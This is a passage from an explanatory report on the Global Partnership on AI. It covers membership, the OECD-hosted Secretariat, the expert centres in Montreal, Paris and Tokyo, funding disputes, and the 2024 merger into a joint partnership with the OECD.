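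Some older members have not had to meet the new condition. The OECD Recommendation on AI had eight adherents from outside the OECD in December 2023. Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation on AI* (2025) reports that Saudi Arabia became one of ten in June 2025. If none withdrew, at most one of India, Senegal and Serbia can have adhered in between, so at least two of them were members without having adhered.

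Saudi Arabia and Malta, both welcomed in February 2026, are the only countries to have joined GPAI since the merger. Although GPAI's ministers had reaffirmed their shared "values of democracy" in December 2024 (GPAI, 2024), no member used the consensus rule to block the application from Saudi Arabia, an absolute monarchy. The formal tie to the OECD has become stricter, but democratic government is not a condition of entry.

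GPAI now has 46 member countries and the European Union. The countries are the OECD's 38 members and Argentina, Brazil, India, Malta, Saudi Arabia, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. Egypt, Peru, Romania and Ukraine have adhered to the Recommendation but are not GPAI members.

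## How did the OECD host the secretariat, and did the arrangement work?

The OECD hosted GPAI's Secretariat from 2020, but GPAI's member governments directed its work. The arrangement lasted through four annual summits. In 2023, talks on a new hosting agreement failed, and the following year the members merged GPAI with the OECD's own work on AI.

### The hosting agreement

The original agreement was a memorandum of understanding between Canada, France and the OECD. The OECD announced in June 2020 that it would host the Secretariat, before the parties had settled all the terms. The memorandum was due to end in December 2023, according to GPAI (2024), the Secretariat's concept note for members on GPAI's future.

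The other founding members were not parties to the memorandum. The 2022 Terms of Reference describe hosting as an agreement "between the OECD and GPAI Members", but the memorandum still in force in 2023 was with Canada and France alone. GPAI's members tried and failed to negotiate a replacement that year, then supported a six-month extension, to 30 June 2024, to allow time to agree on a long-term model. The concept note does not explain why the talks failed.

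### What the Secretariat did

From the start, the Secretariat served the two bodies in which governments sat, the GPAI Council and the Steering Committee. The detailed list of its duties is known only from the 2022 text. Under it, the Secretariat:

- planned the meetings of both bodies, wrote papers for them and helped carry out their decisions
- ran the elections for the Council's incoming chair and for the committee's other government seats
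- prepared background material on countries that applied to join
- reported to members on AI policy analysis at home and abroad
- managed GPAI's communications, and a platform where members and experts could exchange work
- kept the OECD's committee on digital policy informed about GPAI's projects

All of this was "subject to the availability of funding". The Secretariat could also co-ordinate administration across GPAI, but not "any technical or substantive aspects" of the experts' work. For example, it could organise the meeting at which ministers discussed a report on data governance, but the experts were responsible for the report itself.

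The explicit limit may date from 2022, but the division of labour behind it existed from the start. Under the June 2020 launch statement, reposted by FCC Singapore, the Centres of Expertise in Montreal and Paris were to support the experts' research.

### The OECD as an observer

The OECD was also a permanent observer of GPAI's governing bodies from the beginning, and in 2021 it contributed experts to the working groups. Under GPAI's 2022 text, OECD officials could attend meetings of every body and "contribute substantively to agenda items", but as observers they could not vote. Each working group invited the OECD to take part so that the experts knew about its work on AI and did not duplicate it. The OECD's member countries, including those outside GPAI, could jointly send one "rapporteur" to observe the Steering Committee.

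An OECD policy analyst could therefore comment on the substance of a GPAI project, but the Secretariat's staff, who also worked at the OECD, could not. This arrangement gave the experts access to the OECD's knowledge without letting the OECD manage their research, but it depended on OECD staff keeping the two roles separate.

The OECD expected to benefit too. In a 2020 blog post, it predicted that GPAI's pilots and experiments would strengthen the evidence for the OECD's policy analysis. It also expected GPAI to spread the AI Principles beyond the countries that had already adhered to them.

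The 2022 text required every GPAI publication to carry a disclaimer that GPAI was a separate entity from the OECD and that its opinions were not those of the OECD or its members. GPAI's *Multistakeholder Experts Group Plenary Annual Report* carries this disclaimer and adds that the report gives the experts' personal opinions, not necessarily those of their employers, GPAI or its members. This let the OECD host GPAI without taking responsibility for reports that OECD members had not approved.

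### The centres in Montreal and Paris

Two centres outside the OECD supported the experts. The International Centre of Expertise in Montréal for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (CEIMIA) supported the working groups on responsible AI and data governance, and handled enquiries about the Experts Group as a whole. A centre at Inria, France's national research institute for digital science, supported the groups on the future of work and on innovation and commercialisation.

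Under the 2022 text, the centres planned the experts' meetings, helped them carry out projects and hired contractors. They also ran the elections for the experts' chair and the non-government seats on the Steering Committee, so the OECD-based Secretariat had no part in choosing the experts' representatives.

CEIMIA is a non-profit organisation with its own board. In March 2024 the board's chair was Marc-Etienne Ouimette, who led AI policy at Amazon Web Services, according to CEIMIA's *Activity Report* (2025). CEIMIA also ran projects separate from GPAI's.

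In December 2023 GPAI's ministers approved a third centre, in Tokyo, to support work on generative AI. The first two were in Canada and France. The Tokyo centre opened on 1 July 2024 at Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology, according to the ITU Association of Japan's *GPAI Tokyo Innovation Workshop 2025*.

### Who paid

GPAI had no single budget. The Secretariat, the centres and the experts' projects each had their own sources of money.

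In 2021 GPAI expected members to fund the Secretariat mainly through voluntary contributions, though they could also lend staff. The 2022 text kept the payments formally voluntary but introduced equal shares, which members had to commit before the year began unless the Council granted an exception. By 2024 the contribution was EUR 54,000, the same for Senegal as for the United States unless the Council made an exception. If all 29 members paid, the Secretariat received about EUR 1.6 million a year.

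The centres' home countries paid for them, and the 2022 text ruled out using the Secretariat's budget for this. Canada's federal government and Quebec jointly announced up to C$15 million over five years for the Montreal centre (Lowey, *Ottawa and Quebec team up with $15-million investment to advance responsible AI*, 2020). The other members' contributions were still unknown at the launch, according to Science|Business' *Global artificial intelligence research council launches* (2020).

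Alan Paic, the head of the Secretariat, told a United Nations forum in October 2023 that France and Canada had historically provided the basic project budget, according to a rough live transcript, the Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2023* (2023). The 2022 text allowed for a common fund to which all members could contribute, but only once the Executive Council had written procedures for it. Nearly a year later, Paic still described the fund as something to come.

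Projects could also receive money from individual governments and outside partners. Under the 2022 text, any single member could veto significant support through a centre. This gave countries that did not pay for the centres some control over them, but it also made outside funding less certain.

### The case against the design

The September 2024 commentary from Brookings criticised how GPAI divided control, raised money and explained its purpose. Its author, Andrew Wyckoff, was the OECD's director for science, technology and innovation for more than a decade and oversaw the creation of its working party on AI, according to Brookings' *Andrew Wyckoff*. He retired in July 2023, according to the OECD's *Andrew Wyckoff*, so he was a senior OECD official for GPAI's first three years. He knew the arrangement well, but he was also judging an organisation that had been a partner and at times a rival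 to work he had led. His article praises the OECD's record on AI and welcomes the merger.

#### Control by two founders

Wyckoff argued that Canada and France had really wanted an independent institution under their own leadership, and used the OECD because it was legally and administratively convenient. He wrote that because the centres in Montreal and Paris oversaw the working groups, two countries in effect ran all the substantive work. Other members felt little ownership of that work.

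The formal rules gave the centres less power than this. Under the 2022 text, the centres assisted the working groups, governments approved the projects, and the experts were responsible for the results. But Canada and France provided most of the regular project money and the staff who supported the experts, which could have given them considerable influence without any formal right to decide.

CEIMIA's own figures give some support to Wyckoff's view. One of its five strategic objectives was to showcase AI expertise from Quebec and the rest of Canada, and 56% of the projects it supported involved Canadian experts or organisations, although that percentage also covers CEIMIA's own projects. The objective was natural for a centre funded by Canadian taxpayers, but awkward for one serving 29 members.

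The OECD was a permanent observer and had experts in the working groups, so Wyckoff overstated the problem when he wrote that even the OECD had no clear way to contribute meaningfully. Other countries had a weaker position. The 2022 text let their national AI institutes support projects, but in October 2023 Paic still described this as a future arrangement.

#### Unstable funding

Wyckoff wrote that, to attract members, GPAI's organisers let them expect that contributions would be minimal, voluntary or in kind. By his account, the resulting uncertainty led to frequent staff turnover and slowed GPAI's early work. The 2021 FAQ confirms that contributions were voluntary, and the move to equal shares suggests that members saw a problem.

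He also wrote that separate centres made it hard to fund the working groups, since it is "nearly impossible" for one government to give money to another. The Montreal centre, CEIMIA, did receive money from other governments. In its accounts, it reported C$5.4 million from the United Kingdom for work on data justice, data trusts and carbon neutrality, and C$1.5 million from Singapore for a project on privacy-enhancing technologies. CEIMIA was a non-profit, so these governments were not paying the Canadian state. Inria, a public institute, may have had more difficulty. Even in Montreal, the money was for particular projects and could not replace a stable common budget.

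Wyckoff estimated that a new international body needs at least US$5 million to US$7 million a year, guaranteed for five years. The Secretariat's income was far below that, but it was only one part of GPAI's funding. The pledge for Montreal added up to C$3 million a year, and France paid for Paris. GPAI's total resources may have been close to Wyckoff's minimum, but the members as a group controlled only a small part of them.

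#### An unclear mission

According to Wyckoff, the experts expected to shape policy but governments wanted practical tools, which frustrated the experts and left GPAI with few useful results and little visibility.

By October 2023 Inma Martinez, the chair of the Experts Group, shared the governments' view. She told the Internet Governance Forum that the Council had asked for "real actionable solutions", and she praised a project on detecting AI-generated content because it was "not a policy, not a framework" but a usable asset. The mandate was evidently clear to her, though she could not speak for the frustrations of some 150 experts.

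Martinez's account also contains evidence of a problem. She said that at a two-day workshop in Montreal in September 2023, when GPAI was more than three years old, everyone felt that governments and experts were working together in the same room for the first time. CEIMIA counted 59 government delegates and 19 GPAI experts there.

Yoichi Iida, a senior Japanese official, told the same forum that GPAI had struggled to get its message to the rest of the world. As lead chair, Japan responded with GPAI's first ministerial declaration and more than 20 side events at the Tokyo summit.

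It is harder to judge whether GPAI produced too little. By March 2024 CEIMIA, the Montreal centre, had counted 34 applied results from 28 projects, including its own. That year's results included a technical demonstration of a privacy-enhancing technology and a framework for comparing AI regulations. These numbers show that the centre was productive, but they don't measure how many governments used its work.

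### The choice in 2024

In March 2024 the members' working group on GPAI's future proposed two options. GPAI could keep its structure and move the Secretariat out of the OECD, or it could form a joint partnership with the OECD under the GPAI name. The Executive Council chose the joint partnership on 7 March.

Keeping the old structure would have preserved the experts' independence, but GPAI would have needed a new host in less than four months. The joint partnership removed the need for a hosting agreement, because the OECD's ordinary financial rules would apply. According to the concept note, it would also lower costs, because there would no longer be two overlapping secretariats.

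Members still had to settle the position of the centres and of countries outside the OECD. The Executive Council approved a draft on 4 June on condition that it clarified the centres' role. One member, unnamed in the concept note, then asked for further guarantees on equal treatment and control of the budget.

The Executive Council approved the final version on 26 June and gave ministers until 28 June to object. The normal period was two weeks, but the hosting extension ended on 30 June.

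### The bodies that replaced the original ones

The new partnership operates under OECD rules of procedure, and its members decide by consensus. The concept note set up four main parts:

- **The Council** is a meeting of ministers, normally once a year. It gives general direction and endorses the Plenary's decisions.
- **The Plenary** is the main working body. Representatives of all members meet at least twice a year to agree on the work programme and budget, admit new members and approve publications.
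- **The Steering Group** prepares the Plenary's decisions but makes none itself. It includes interested governments, the three centres, the heads of the expert working groups, and representatives of business, civil society, trade unions and the technical community.
- **The expert community** combines GPAI's Experts Group with the OECD's own network of AI experts.

The table compares the rules in the 2022 Terms of Reference with those in the 2024 concept note.

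| | 2022 text | 2024 concept note |
|---|---|---|
| Secretariat's part in reports | None in their substance | Drafts them in consultation with experts |
| Approval of reports | All the project's expert leads | All member governments, by consensus |
| Mixed committee | Made some decisions, by a two-thirds majority | Advises only |
| Experts' terms | Three years, renewable | No time limit |
| Choice of experts | Member-nominated or self-nominated; governments appointed them | Members nominate; the Secretariat can also invite |
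| Secretariat's funding | Equal shares from members | OECD's AI budget, plus fees from members that do not pay into the OECD's core budget |
| Centres | Funded by their home countries | Funded by their home countries |

The Secretariat's role changed most. Previously, it had to leave the substance of reports to the experts. Now it consults the experts but writes the outline and the full document itself, and the Plenary decides whether to publish. A single government can therefore hold up a report under the GPAI name. However, the experts' work now has a more direct route into OECD policy, which Wyckoff considered one of the merger's main benefits.

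The experts and centres can still work outside the official programme and publish those projects under a separate "affiliated brand", with a different visual identity and no money from the partnership's budget. Members have three weeks to comment on a proposal, but the concept note does not give them a veto.

The annual fee is EUR 20,000, less than half the old contribution. OECD countries do not pay it because they already fund the OECD's core budget. The eight member countries outside the OECD would together pay EUR 160,000 a year, so the partnership now depends mainly on the OECD's own finances.

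All members have equal standing in the partnership's decisions, whether or not they belong to the OECD. The budget is a partial exception. The Plenary approves it, but it is part of the overall OECD budget, which OECD members adopt.

### The partnership in 2026

GPAI officially marked the change at its Belgrade summit in December 2024, according to CEIMIA's *In the spotlight*. GPAI still has its original name, its foundation in the OECD AI Principles, a council of ministers, a community of outside experts and the centres in Montreal and Paris. The expert community now has over 500 members, according to the OECD, compared with about 150 before the merger.

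The centres have kept some of the original projects going. A student programme that began in 2021 under the working group on the future of work now connects students on three continents, according to the OECD's *About the Centres of the GPAI Expert Community*. The centres also support a network of laboratories that study AI's effects on work. The network planned to add members and start joint research in 2026.

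The yearly workshops for governments and experts have also continued. The Tokyo workshop in May 2025 drew more than 170 participants from 41 countries, and the organisers reported its proposals to the Plenary the next month. Montreal hosted the workshop again in May 2026, according to CEIMIA's *Innovation Workshop Associated with the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* (2026). The Tokyo and Montreal organisers described their workshops as "associated" with GPAI, which suggests the separate branding is in use.

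GPAI's purpose now openly includes policy. The 2022 text steered it away from developing high-level policy, but the Plenary now discusses AI governance and approves policy analysis and guidance. In a February 2026 statement, the co-chairs promised "policy-relevant knowledge and practical tools" (GPAI, 2026).
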